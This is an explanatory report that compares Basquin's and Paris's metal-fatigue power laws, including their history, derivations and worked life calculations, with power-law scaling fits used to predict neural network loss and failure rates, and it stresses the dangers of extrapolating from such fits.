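# Basquin's and Paris's fatigue laws compared with power-law fits for neural network failures

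## What is a power-law fit, and why compare metal fatigue with neural network failure?

Metal fatigue is the cracking and breaking of a metal part under repeated loads, each too small to break the part alone. Engineers predict it with two equations. Basquin's law relates the stress in each load cycle to the number of cycles the part survives, and Paris's law relates the loading at the tip of a crack to the distance the crack grows per cycle. Both are power laws that were first fitted to test results, and engineers rely on them for aircraft, pressure vessels and bridges. Over the past decade, AI researchers have fitted power laws to neural networks, first to their average error and more recently to their failures. Whether these newer fits deserve as much confidence as the fatigue laws depends on why engineers trust the fatigue laws.

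### Why a designer counts cycles

A wire paper clip bent back and forth at one spot will break after perhaps 15 or 20 bends, according to *Foreseeing Failure*, a UC Santa Barbara news article about fatigue research at the university. No single bend would break the wire on its own, so asking how many bends of a given size it can withstand is more useful than asking whether a given bend is safe.

The paper clip is a poor model of a bridge in one respect. Roberto Leon, a civil engineer at Virginia Tech, distinguishes failure after a few violent cycles, as in a paper clip, from failure after very many gentle ones, and holds that the underlying processes differ fundamentally. Ritchie and Iwand (2024), in *So just like bending a paper clip?*, examined clips they had broken by bending and twisting, and concluded that the metal hardens and then tears under overload, which is not fatigue. Two things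 can both break after some number of repetitions for different reasons, and this caution also applies to neural networks.

Railways had a practical need to know how many loads a part could survive. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) recounts that a locomotive axle broke at Versailles in 1842 and 60 people died. In the late 1850s, the Prussian railway engineer August Wöhler measured how far axles bent in service over 22,000 km of running, using a scriber that scratched the largest deflection of each trip onto a zinc plate. He expected the bearings to wear out after about 200,000 miles, and the worst bends came less than once a mile, so an axle that could survive 200,000 of them would be good enough. To judge an axle this way, he needed to know how many bends it could survive, not just whether it was strong enough.

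Designers still set lifetimes in load cycles. Meeker, Escobar and colleagues (2022), in *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions*, describe the rules for turbine disks in commercial jet engines. The manufacturer declares a life in take-off and landing cycles, and a disk that reaches it must leave service even if it has not cracked. Stents and heart valves have a design life of 10 years (400 million heartbeats) or 15 years (600 million).

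Numbers like these are hard to test directly, because a laboratory will not run many specimens if each one takes years. Engineers therefore test at higher stresses, where specimens fail quickly. They fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate the life at the lower stress of normal service, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

### Power laws and logarithmic axes

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b, where the constant a sets the overall scale of y and the exponent b sets how strongly y changes with x. Multiplying x by k multiplies y by k^b, whatever the starting value of x. If fatigue life depends on stress with an exponent of −5, for example, doubling the stress cuts the life to 1/32 of its original value, and raising the stress by only 10% cuts the life by nearly 40%.

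Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a + b·log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. On logarithmic axes equal distances stand for equal multiplications (each tenfold step is called a decade), so a power law plots as a straight line and anyone with a ruler can read off its exponent. The American engineer Basquin plotted fatigue lives in this way in 1910, mostly with Wöhler's numbers from fifty or sixty years earlier, according to Schütz.

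The term "power law" can also describe a probability distribution in which the chance of a value x falls in proportion to x^−α. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to strongly affect the average. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the example of American towns and cities, whose average population in the 2000 census was 8,226. That average is of little use because so many people live in places hundreds of times larger. Research on neural networks uses the term in both senses, sometimes in the same argument.

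A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law of either kind. Clauset and colleagues showed this by drawing 100 numbers from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential and a log-normal (in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve). All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. At that sample size, even the statistical test they recommend did not reliably reject a power law for the exponential and log-normal samples; it needed more data. They also examined 24 real data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, and ruled the power law out for several of them.

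Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and one or two decades is often short enough. An exponential bends downwards on logarithmic axes, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) points out, but the bend is noticeable only over a wide enough range. Meeker and colleagues call curvature "ubiquitous" in fatigue plots of stress against life on logarithmic axes, especially where tests at low stress give long lives. Basquin's straight line is therefore an approximation over part of the range.

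### Inside the data and beyond it

Using a fitted curve within the range of the data it was fitted to is interpolation, and using it outside that range is extrapolation.

Suppose a laboratory counts failures, y, at several values of x between 1 and 100, where x might be hours of running or thousands of attempts. One analyst fits a power law, y = 10·x^0.5. Another allows for a slight bend on log-log axes and fits log y = 1.0588 + 0.2647·u + 0.1176·u², where u is the base-10 logarithm of x.

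| x | Power law | Bent curve | Bent curve ÷ power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 32 | 28 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 100 | 115 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 816 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The two curves differ by no more than 15% between 1 and 100. If repeated measurements scatter by 20 or 30%, as they easily might, both analysts can claim a good fit. But at 10,000, one analyst expects 1,000 failures and the other expects 10,000. Many more measurements below 100 would eventually distinguish the curves, but a few at 1,000 would do so sooner. Clauset and colleagues make the same point about rare events such as major earthquakes, where forms that are indistinguishable within the data "can differ enormously" in the far tail.

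*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) discusses a fatigue test on springs in which the engineers wanted to estimate the number of cycles by which 10% of springs would fail. A model with the usual power-law form for the effect of stroke (how far the spring moves in each cycle) gave 900 million cycles. A model that left stroke untransformed gave 84 million from the same data. The power law fit the data better, but not by enough to rule out the alternative. Experience with similar materials also favoured the power law, but the conservative choice was to design for the lower estimate.

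Escobar and Meeker report an earlier writer's view on acceleration factors, the ratio of life in service to life on test. Evans thought factors of 10 were reasonable and much larger ones were mostly "figments of the imagination". This rule of thumb comes from one field and may not hold in another, but it shows how cautious people with long experience of such curves can be about extrapolating from them.

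### Scaling fits and the failures of neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training process tunes on examples. Training a large network is expensive, so researchers first train a series of small ones, measure how well each performs, and fit a curve of performance against network size or quantity of data. They use this curve, called a scaling fit, to predict the large network's performance before paying to train it. The usual measure of performance is the loss, a score of prediction error on which lower is better.

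Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 of them fitted a quantified law, in most cases a power law. Among papers that reported the number of data points per fit, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law holds over. Even careful teams sometimes disagree on the exponent. An influential 2020 study concluded that training data should grow as the 0.74 power of model size, while a 2022 study concluded that the two should grow roughly in proportion. Follow-up work traced much of the disagreement to details such as the learning-rate schedule and which parameters the researchers counted.

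The fitted form differs from Basquin's in one respect that matters for the exponent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write the loss as

L = E + A·N^−α,

where N is the number of parameters and E is a floor that no increase in N removes. Because of E, the loss itself does not plot as a straight line on logarithmic axes. An analyst who leaves the floor out and draws a straight line regardless can underestimate the exponent by more than a factor of two. With the floor included the power law did well in their tests: for loss against quantity of data, its mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve.

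Good practice in this field now includes checking a fit beyond the range of data used to make it. Every plot of a fit in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes points that the fit didn't use. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict a robot's surroundings, fitted curves to 47 snapshots of models with between 22 million and 2 billion parameters, then measured the error on 33 snapshots of models with 4 and 8 billion. This tests extrapolation, but only up to four times the size of the largest model in the fit, well short of a factor of ten. Some curves also change direction. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) gives the example of double descent, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again, so a fit to the first fall alone would miss the rise.

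Failure is different from average loss. Here it means a wrong output, such as a false answer to a mathematics problem; a forbidden output, such as instructions that the developer meant the system to refuse to give; or a long task that the system drops or never completes. Someone has to decide what counts as failure, and the same is true for metal. Depending on the application, an engineer may count a part as failed when it fractures, when a crack first appears, or when a crack reaches a critical size.

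Some neural network fits use the number of repetitions as their variable, as fatigue curves do. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the negative logarithm of the average success rate on a set of problems falls as a power law in the number of attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to use 900 queries to forecast how a model will behave over 90,000. The practical problem is the same as Wöhler's, since the user can run only a short test and uses a curve to predict behavior over much longer use.

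Engineering has two familiar patterns for trusting such a curve. Aerodynamic calculations rest on the equations of fluid motion, and a designer can predict roughly where an approximation will break down. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has no such derivation, but chip makers planned around it for decades, knowing that it might stop. Scaling fits look more like Moore's law. The fatigue laws follow a third pattern, because they are also fitted curves, yet regulators accept them as part of the case that an aircraft is safe to fly.

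### Three grounds for trusting a fitted curve

Escobar and Meeker insist that extrapolation needs a justification, either a physical model of the failure process or enough experience with similar tests. They don't accept the lack of another method as a justification. Safety engineering adds a third, which is to leave enough room for error that a wrong curve does no harm. This report calls the three justifications mechanism, coverage and margin.

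A mechanism describes the process that produces a curve, explains the curve's shape, and identifies the conditions under which that shape should change. The best evidence for a mechanism is a prediction made before the tests, such as an exponent derived from theory or a break in the curve where theory had placed one. An exponent obtained only by fitting the data is not evidence of this kind. Escobar and Meeker describe a test on light-emitting diodes in which the harshest combination of temperature and current caused a new kind of failure. The engineers who first tried to use those data obtained physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, and they dropped the points once they recognised that a different process was at work. The mechanism behind neural network scaling fits is less settled. One popular idea is that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the training data, but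 Barkeshli and colleagues obtained scaling laws from artificial sequences that contained no power laws.

Coverage means that the tests include the conditions of use, so that the curve only interpolates. The tests have to match the material, the temperature and the kind of failure, as well as cover the range of x. A simple check is to replace the formula with another that fits equally well. If the prediction barely changes, it depends mainly on the data and not on the choice of formula. In the table above, a prediction at x = 50 would pass this check, but one at x = 10,000 would fail. A stronger check is to compare the prediction with measurements taken under the conditions of use and left out of the fit.

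A margin is a deliberate gap between what the curve predicts and what the designer permits. Wöhler proposed a safety factor of two on fatigue strength. For turbine disks, American rules estimate the life by which one disk in a thousand would fail, and set the limit at the lower 95% confidence bound on that estimate. To test whether the margin is what keeps a part safe, one can compare it with the curve's past errors, or ask whether the part would still be safe if a cruder curve replaced the present one. Both tests require a fair idea of how large the errors can get. For the springs, halving the life predicted by the power law would still have permitted 450 million cycles, while the other curve gave only 84 million.

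## How do Basquin's law and Paris's law predict the life of a part?

An engineer uses Basquin's law to estimate how many load cycles a sound part will survive, and Paris's law to estimate how many more cycles a cracked part will survive. To fit Basquin's law, a laboratory cycles many specimens until they break and records how many cycles each one lasted. To fit Paris's law, it measures the length of a crack every few hundred or few thousand cycles and calculates how fast the crack is growing.

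### From Wöhler's tables to Basquin's line

In 1860, Wöhler calculated the load that a railway axle could carry for 200,000 bends. He had no fatigue tests to draw on, so he had to estimate the strength of the metal. He then spent a decade running the tests. According to Schütz, his first machine bent axles as they rotated, but it ran so slowly that he designed others to load smaller specimens, some of them notched. His final report, in 1870, concluded that stress amplitude, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, mattered most. A steady pull added to the cycle also did harm. Wöhler estimated that a connecting rod, which is alternately pulled and pushed, must be stronger than a bridge member, which is only pulled, in the ratio 9 to 5.

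Wöhler published his results as tables. His successor Spangenberg plotted them as curves in the 1870s, but he used linear axes, which crowd the shorter lives together. If the axis runs to several million cycles, all the lives below 100,000 fall in the first few per cent of its width. Basquin used logarithmic axes in 1910, and the sloping part of the curve came out close to a straight line. He listed the line's constants for various metals, but his data still came mostly from Wöhler's tests. Schütz infers from this that engineers had collected few new data in the intervening half-century.

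### Computing a life from Basquin's law

The usual modern form of the law is

σa = σf'·(2N)^b.

Here σa is the stress amplitude and N is the number of cycles to failure. The law uses 2N because each cycle contains two reversals of load, one up and one down. The coefficient σf' is the amplitude at which the line, extended to the left, would predict failure after a single reversal. The exponent b is negative and is near −0.1 for most smooth metal specimens. Both constants come from tests on the metal.

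D'Antuono (2019), in *An analytical relation between Weibull's and Basquin's laws*, gives constants for a generic steel: a coefficient of 1,796.4 MPa and an exponent of −0.1. He writes the law with N in place of 2N, so the coefficient has to be multiplied by 2^0.1 to fit the form above, which makes σf' about 1,925 MPa. Suppose that a part made of this steel carries an amplitude of 500 MPa. Solving for the life gives

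2N = (σa/σf')^(1/b) = (500/1,925)^(−10) ≈ 717,000 reversals,

or about 358,000 cycles.

Because b is −0.1, the life is proportional to the stress to the power −10. At 550 MPa the part would last only 138,000 cycles. If the real stress is 5% higher than the engineer's figure, the predicted life is 63% too long. This is one reason Wöhler's measurements of the loads in service mattered as much as his tests.

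D'Antuono uses the line only between two cut-offs. The upper one is 900 MPa, the tensile strength of the steel, which the amplitude reaches at about 1,000 cycles. The lower one is 451 MPa, reached at about a million cycles. He takes this as the fatigue limit, the stress below which the part should last indefinitely, though how far tests support such a limit is disputed. From the upper cut-off to the lower, the stress falls by about half and the life increases about a thousandfold.

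The constants usually come from a least-squares fit to the logarithms of stress and life. The fit treats life as the uncertain quantity and assumes that log-life is normally distributed with the same spread at every stress. The fitted line runs through the middle of the data, so about half the specimens should fail sooner than it predicts. A designer who wants most parts to survive needs a lower line.

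### Short lives and uneven loads

Basquin's law works badly for parts that fail after a few hundred or a few thousand cycles. At such high stresses the metal yields in every cycle, so its strain (the fraction by which it stretches) can grow a great deal while the stress barely rises. In the 1950s Coffin and Manson, working separately, related life to the plastic part of the strain, the part that does not spring back when the load comes off:

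Δεp/2 = εf'·(2N)^c.

Here Δεp/2 is the plastic strain amplitude, εf' is a constant of the metal, and c is usually between −0.5 and −0.7. Engineers add this to Basquin's law to cover short and long lives with one equation:

Δε/2 = (σf'/E)·(2N)^b + εf'·(2N)^c,

where Δε/2 is the total strain amplitude and E is the elastic stiffness of the metal. The Basquin term dominates at long lives and the plastic term at short ones. A sum of two power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law, and on logarithmic axes it bends from one slope to the other.

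Basquin's law also assumes that every cycle is the same size. Miner's sum extends it to uneven loads. Palmgren proposed the idea in 1924 for ball bearings, and Miner published it again in 1945. If a part would last N₁ cycles at one stress, then n₁ cycles at that stress use up a fraction n₁/N₁ of its life. The part should fail when the fractions from all the stresses add up to one:

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1.

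Suppose the steel part above undergoes 50,000 cycles a year at 500 MPa and another 5,000 at 600 MPa, a stress at which it would last about 58,000 cycles. The yearly damage is 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23, so the part should last a little under four and a half years. The 600 MPa cycles are one in eleven of the total but cause 38% of the damage.

The sum does not account for the order of the loads, which affects how real cracks grow. The American engineer Paul Paris noted in his doctoral thesis, *The Growth of Cracks Due to Variations in Load* (1962), that changing the load level during a test delays crack growth. He called existing studies of accumulated damage "naive and inadequate" given the importance of the problem, and thought they might have failed partly because they did not follow the crack.

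### How Paris arrived at the stress intensity range

Wöhler had seen that cracks could take years to grow. Fine lines in some cast-steel axles looked like harmless seams from forging, but after several years in service they had spread 20 mm or more into the metal. His tables, and later Basquin's line, showed only when a part failed.

Three passenger jet crashes in the mid-1950s made crack growth a pressing problem. Investigators suspected that cracks had formed in the fuselages, but they didn't know how fatigue, stress and fracture were related. According to the University of Washington's *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (2021), Paris joined Boeing in 1955, while it was developing its first passenger jet, and the company asked him to look into the crashes.

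The idea he needed came from George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory. As Johnson and Paris (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled, Irwin and others had identified the stress intensity factor, K, as a measure of the local stress at a crack tip and as the driving force for the crack's growth. In a perfectly elastic material, the stress at a small distance r straight ahead of the tip is

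σ = K/√(2πr).

All cracks that tension pulls open have this same pattern of stress around the tip, whatever the shape of the part. The load, the crack length and the geometry affect the pattern only through K, which scales it up or down. The range of K over one load cycle is the stress intensity range:

ΔK = Y·Δσ·√(πa).

Δσ is the stress range, the highest stress minus the lowest, measured well away from the crack. The length a is the depth of a crack that starts from an edge, or half the length of a crack in the middle of a plate. Y corrects for geometry and equals 1 for a central crack in a very wide plate. ΔK is in MPa√m when stress is in MPa and length is in metres. Doubling the stress range doubles ΔK, and so does making the crack four times as long.

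The elastic formula gives an infinite stress at the crack tip, but in a real metal a small zone there yields instead. Paris calculated the size of that zone and argued that at ordinary stresses it is too small to disturb the stresses around it, so K should still control what happens inside. Many specialists doubted this because crack growth depends on yielding, which the theory behind K leaves out.

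Paris hypothesized that, in a given material, two cracks with the same history of K at their tips should grow at the same rate. Engineers now call this assumption similitude, and it lets them use tests on laboratory plates to predict crack growth in aircraft wings. Paris checked it against published tests by McEvily and Illg on 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy used in airframes. When he plotted growth rate against K, the results from panels 2 inches wide and 12 inches wide fell on a single curve.

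That agreement might have arisen because every panel was pulled from its ends. Paris therefore ran a different kind of test, in which forces pushed the two faces of the crack apart. In this test K falls as the crack lengthens, whereas it rises in a panel pulled from its ends. The growth rates still matched the band of results from the ordinary panels. The same plots showed that the average load had much less effect than the load range, and that loading frequency had almost none, which is why the law uses ΔK.

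Because the crack lengthens during a test, K changes even when the load cycles stay the same. Paris calculated how much K changes while the crack crosses its own yielded zone, and found that the data still lined up when this change was as large as a quarter. He also treated growth as continuous, although experimenters had seen cracks stay still for several cycles and then jump. His da/dN, the growth per cycle, is therefore an average over many cycles.

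### Three rejections and a free exponent

Paris wrote his first paper on the subject while he was an assistant professor at the University of Washington, between 1957 and 1960. Three leading journals rejected it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Former professor Paris' law of engineering lives on beyond his death*. It appeared in January 1961 in *The Trend in Engineering*, a much less prominent publication. Industry showed little interest until 1969, when an F-111 fighter-bomber lost a wing and crashed. The US Air Force and the civil aviation authority then made fracture analysis part of aircraft design, according to Washington University's *Paul C. Paris, pioneer of fracture mechanics, honored for his work*.

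Researchers had already published several laws of crack growth, and these disagreed. In 1953, Head modelled the metal ahead of the crack as a row of small elements that harden until they break. Written in terms of ΔK, his law makes the growth rate proportional to ΔK³. In 1958, Frost and Dugdale made the rate proportional to Δσ³·a, which does not depend on ΔK alone. Liu argued from the size of the yielded zone that the rate is proportional to ΔK².

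The competing laws of Head, of Frost and Dugdale, and of Liu each seemed to have experimental support. Researchers usually checked a law by integrating it, choosing axes on which it would give a straight line, and plotting the crack lengths from a single test. Under Head's law, a plot of 1/√a against the number of cycles should be straight, where a is the crack length. Under the other two laws, a plot of the logarithm of a should be straight. Both kinds of plot came out straight because, as Paris saw, the growth rate in any one test varied by less than a factor of ten, which is too narrow a range to determine a slope. When he plotted the whole series of tests on 12-inch plates together on logarithmic axes, the slope was close to 4, whereas Liu's law required 2 and Head's required 3.

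Paris and Erdogan made this objection central to *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws* (1963). They showed that the competing laws, including an earlier one of Paris's own, could all agree with the same small sample of data while contradicting one another. They suggested that validating a law may need many specimens and growth rates spread over many orders of magnitude. Data covering a short range on logarithmic axes can fail to distinguish between laws, and in this case the choice of law affected the safety of aircraft.

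In his thesis Paris wrote the new law with a fixed exponent,

da/dN = (ΔK)⁴/M,

where M depends on the metal and on conditions such as the environment. The fourth power described a second aluminium alloy as well, and it gave the broad trend when he put several steels and a titanium alloy on one plot. He called the law empirical, and he had deliberately avoided assuming any model of how the metal breaks.

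The fourth power did not last as a general rule. Tests on copper alloys suggested an exponent nearer 6, although the stress in some of those specimens was high enough to yield the whole cross-section, where K loses its meaning. Other metals gave slopes nearer 3. Engineers now leave the exponent free and fit it to each metal:

da/dN = C·ΔK^m.

For most structural metals, m is between 2 and 4. Why it so often exceeds Liu's value of 2 depends on the physics at the crack tip. The units of C change with m, so the C values of two metals can be compared only if the metals have the same m.

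### The three regions of the growth curve

Paris's law covers only the middle of the growth curve. *Crack propagation modeling*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, divides crack growth into three stages. At low ΔK, the crack is near its threshold, the value of ΔK (often a few MPa√m in steel) below which it does not measurably grow. The curve is very steep here, and a small rise in load can make a dormant crack start growing.

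Above the threshold, the curve straightens into the power-law region, where C and m apply. In the last stage, the highest K in the cycle approaches the metal's fracture toughness, K_IC, and the crack grows faster than the power law predicts. Once K reaches K_IC, the crack runs through the part in a single loading. The largest tolerable crack is therefore the length at which K, under the highest expected load, equals K_IC.

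D'Antuono points out that Paris's law resembles Basquin's law. Each is a straight line on log-log axes, cut off at both ends, and smoother equations follow the data better. For crack growth, a common one is the NASGRO equation, whose curve bends down towards the threshold and up towards fracture. Engineers still use the plain power laws because they are easy to handle, and Paris's law can be integrated by hand.

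### From growth rate to life

To get a life from a growth rate, the engineer adds up the cycles that the crack needs for each small step in length. Substituting the definition of ΔK into Paris's law gives

da/dN = C·(Y·Δσ·√π)^m·a^(m/2).

If Y and Δσ stay constant, everything on the right except a^(m/2) is a fixed number. Turning the equation over gives the cycles spent on each small step,

dN = da / [C·(Y·Δσ·√π)^m·a^(m/2)],

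and summing these from the starting length a₀ to the final length a_f gives, for any m other than 2,

N = [a₀^(1−m/2) − a_f^(1−m/2)] / [(m/2 − 1)·C·(Y·Δσ·√π)^m].

When m is exactly 2, the difference in the numerator becomes the logarithm of a_f/a₀.

With Y = 1, a stress range of 100 MPa, m = 3 and C = 10⁻¹¹ (for growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m), Paris's law predicts that a crack will grow from 1 mm to 25 mm in about 909,000 cycles. The term (Y·Δσ·√π)³ is (177.2)³, or about 5.57 million, and multiplying it by C and by m/2 − 1 = 0.5 gives 2.78 × 10⁻⁵. The two length terms are 1/√0.001 = 31.6 and 1/√0.025 = 6.3. Dividing their difference, 25.3, by 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ gives the number of cycles.

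| Crack length | ΔK (MPa√m) | Growth per cycle (nanometres) | Cycles since the crack was 1 mm long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 mm | 7.9 | 5.0 | 333,000 |
| 5 mm | 12.5 | 20 | 628,000 |
| 10 mm | 17.7 | 56 | 777,000 |
| 25 mm | 28.0 | 220 | 909,000 |

At the start, each cycle lengthens the crack by 1.8 nanometres, the width of about seven iron atoms. By the end, the crack grows 125 times as fast. It is shorter than 5 mm for 69% of the life, and growing from 1 mm to 2 mm takes more than a third of the whole life.

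The starting length therefore matters far more than the final one. Starting from a 0.5 mm crack raises the life to about 1.38 million cycles, whereas instead increasing the final length from 25 mm to 50 mm adds only 7%. The estimate for the 0.5 mm crack is less certain, because ΔK starts at only 4.0 MPa√m, close to the threshold in many steels. A long crack at that level might grow more slowly than the law predicts, or not at all, while very short cracks can grow faster.

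Raising the stress range by 10%, to 110 MPa, cuts the life to about 683,000 cycles if the part still fails when the crack reaches 25 mm. If the part instead fails at a fixed K, the final crack is shorter, a little under 21 mm, and the life is about 666,000 cycles.

The predicted life in this example also depends on the exponent. Suppose we use Paris's original value of m = 4 and choose C so that the law agrees with the m = 3 law at ΔK = 10 MPa√m. At 100 MPa, the predicted life is 973,000 cycles, only 7% more than with m = 3, because ΔK passes through 10 MPa√m during growth and the errors on either side partly cancel. At 200 MPa, the predicted life is 61,000 cycles with m = 4, compared with 114,000 with m = 3.

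In a real part, Y usually changes as the crack lengthens, so engineers add up the crack growth in small steps on a computer. Paris suggested integrating growth data numerically to estimate the remaining life of structures in which inspectors had found cracks.

### What the two laws have in common

In the formula for N, the stress range appears only in the term Δσ^m in the denominator. For fixed starting and final lengths,

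N = constant × Δσ^(−m),

which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. It has the same form as Basquin's law, where N varies with stress to the power 1/b. A part that contains a crack from the beginning should therefore follow an S-N curve with b = −1/m. For m = 3 this is −0.33, compared with −0.1 for the generic steel. On the usual plot, with stress on the vertical axis, the smooth steel has a much flatter line, and its life is much more sensitive to stress. A 10% rise in stress costs the cracked part 25% of its life and the smooth one 61%.

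The difference arises because a smooth specimen spends most of its life before it has a crack that Paris's law can describe. At an amplitude of 500 MPa, the generic steel lasts 358,000 cycles. If the same steel has the growth constants used above, and only the tensile half of each cycle opens the crack (so Δσ is 500 MPa), the crack grows from 1 mm to 25 mm in about 7,300 cycles, or 2% of the total. The constants come from different sources, so this figure is only illustrative, but even if the share were several times larger, the growth of the visible crack would be a small part of the specimen's life.

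The apparent conflict with Paris's thesis is largely about what counts as a crack. Paris cites microscope studies of polished specimens in which cracks appeared within the first 5% of the life, and concludes that growth makes up most of it. Schijve (2003), in *Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century*, explains that fatigue cracks usually begin at the surface, where layers of metal slide back and forth in narrow bands and the air prevents them from sliding back exactly. These cracks may be far smaller than a millimetre, and they can take most of the specimen's life to reach a size at which ΔK predicts their growth. This early period depends on stress much more steeply than the later growth does, which accounts for the flat line of the smooth specimen.

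Manufactured parts often skip this early period because tool marks, burrs and corrosion act as cracks from the first few cycles. Paris cites a study of aircraft components in which more than 90% of the failures began at crack-like flaws or at places where adjoining parts had rubbed together. He recommended treating crack growth as the whole life of such components. Welds also often contain small flaws, so Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures, gives welded joints S-N curves on which life falls as the cube of the stress range, at least up to several million cycles.

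Halving the stress multiplies the life of a cracked part with m = 3 by 8, while the curve for smooth steel would predict a factor of about 1,000. An engineer who used the slope from high-stress tests on polished bars to predict the life of a welded frame at half that stress would overestimate the gain by a factor of more than 100.

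## How much of the two fatigue laws does physics explain?

Basquin and Paris found their exponents by fitting lines to test results. If engineers could derive the exponents from the way metal breaks, they would have a reason to trust the lines beyond the test conditions. Researchers have been trying to do this for more than fifty years. They can explain why a crack starts and why it grows a little in each cycle, and the simplest version of this explanation gives Paris's law an exponent of 2. Most metals have a higher exponent, which has proved much harder to explain.

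### Slip, blunting and striations

A crack starts at the surface when layers of metal slide over each other, a movement metallurgists call slip. Slip can happen in a few badly oriented grains (the small crystals that make up a metal) even when the stress is well below the yield strength, the stress at which the metal as a whole starts to deform permanently.

Once the crack is many grains long, it grows by a different process, which Ritchie (2005) describes in *Incomplete self-similarity and fatigue-crack growth* as alternating blunting and re-sharpening. As the load rises, the metal at the tip shears and the tip opens and becomes rounded, exposing fresh metal. As the load falls, the crack faces come together and the tip folds back into a point. The fresh surfaces do not weld back together, so the crack ends the cycle slightly longer. Each cycle can leave a fine ridge on the fracture surface,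 called a striation, that is visible under a microscope.

The size of the opening at the tip follows from a rough argument. The yielded zone ahead of the crack has a length of about (K/σy)², where σy is the yield strength. The metal in that zone stretches by a strain of about σy/E, where E is the elastic stiffness. Multiplying the length by the strain gives an opening of about K²/(σy·E). If the crack advances by a fixed fraction β of the change in opening, then

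da/dN = β·ΔCTOD ∝ ΔK²/(σy·E),

where ΔCTOD is the change in the crack-tip opening during the cycle. This is Paris's law with m = 2. Neumann and Pelloux published models of this kind in 1969 and 1970, and Ritchie gives 0.35 as the largest possible value of β.

The model's upper limit on crack growth is well above the growth given by Paris's law. For a steel with a yield strength of 600 MPa and a stiffness of 210,000 MPa, at a ΔK of 10 MPa√m, an opening of exactly ΔK²/(σy·E) would be 0.79 micrometres, which allows the crack to advance by up to 280 nanometres per cycle. The growth constants used in the worked example for Paris's law give 10 nanometres. The true opening is smaller than this rough formula suggests, but even a quarter of it would allow 70 nanometres. At a ΔK of 28 MPa√m, the model allows 2,200 nanometres and Paris's law gives 220, so the ratio falls from 28 to 10. Real cracks advance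 by a small fraction of the opening, and that fraction grows with ΔK, so a model with a fixed fraction cannot reproduce an exponent of 3.

### Comparing the model across metals

The blunting model also predicts that if one metal has a quarter of the yield strength of another and the same stiffness, its cracks should grow four times as fast at the same ΔK. Amsterdam, Wiegman and colleagues (2023), in *On the strain energy release rate and fatigue crack growth rate*, tested this on an aluminium alloy used in aircraft. They heated some of the plates to reduce their yield strength from 433 to 108 MPa. Cracks grew at similar rates in the hard and soft plates as long as the highest stress stayed below half the yield strength. The simple prediction therefore failed, though they allow that several effects of yield strength may be cancelling out.

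Stiffness affects crack growth as one would expect if strain at the crack tip controls it. In the 1960s, Frost and Greenan, and separately Pearson, found that the growth rates of metals with very different stiffness, E, fell close to one curve when they divided K by E. *How proper similitude can improve our understanding of crack closure and plasticity* (Alderliesten, 2016) quotes Paris's later remark that no physical model had matched the data better than this division.

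Hertzberg went further and proposed a formula with no constant left to fit. Ciavarella, Paggi and Carpinteri (2008), in *One, no one, and one hundred thousand crack propagation laws*, give it as

da/dN = b·(ΔK/(E·√b))³.

Here b is the Burgers vector, not Basquin's exponent. It is the distance that atoms move in one step of slip, about 0.25 nanometres in iron and 0.29 in aluminium. For steel at a ΔK of 10 MPa√m, the formula gives about 7 nanometres per cycle, close to the 10 nanometres of the worked example. For aluminium, which is a third as stiff, it gives about 170 nanometres. According to Ciavarella and colleagues, the formula seems to hold for steels and aluminium alloys once researchers correct the data for crack faces touching at low load, but it fails for ceramics and concrete. Of the formulas described here, this one comes closest to predicting the constants of Paris's law from known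 properties of a metal. But its exponent of 3 came from the data, and the blunting model, which does derive its exponent, gives 2.

### What the units of Paris's law require

In 1980, the applied mathematician Grigory Barenblatt and his co-author L. R. Botvina asked how much of Paris's law follows from units alone. Crack growth per cycle is a length. K is a stress multiplied by the square root of a length, so dividing ΔK by a stress and squaring the result also gives a length. Any formula for growth that depends on ΔK, the strength and toughness of the metal, the loading and the size of the specimen can therefore take the form

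da/dN = (ΔK/σy)²·Φ(ΔK/K_IC, R, Z),

where Φ is an unknown function and everything inside its brackets is a pure number. The ratio ΔK/K_IC compares the load range at the crack tip with the metal's fracture toughness. R is the lowest stress in the cycle divided by the highest. Z is defined as

Z = σy·√h/K_IC,

where h is a length that describes the specimen, such as its width or thickness. Barenblatt and Botvina also allowed for time and loading frequency, which matter mainly when the surroundings attack the metal.

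Most of the life of a crack passes while ΔK is well below K_IC, so the behaviour of Φ at small ΔK/K_IC is what matters. One possibility is that Φ settles at a fixed value as the ratio gets smaller. The ratio then drops out of the formula, leaving

da/dN = (ΔK/σy)²·Φ(R, Z),

which is Paris's law with m = 2. Barenblatt called this complete similarity. The derivation makes no mention of blunting, so the blunting model's exponent of 2 is less impressive than it first appears. Any model in which growth depends only on ΔK and on properties measured in units of stress must have the same exponent.

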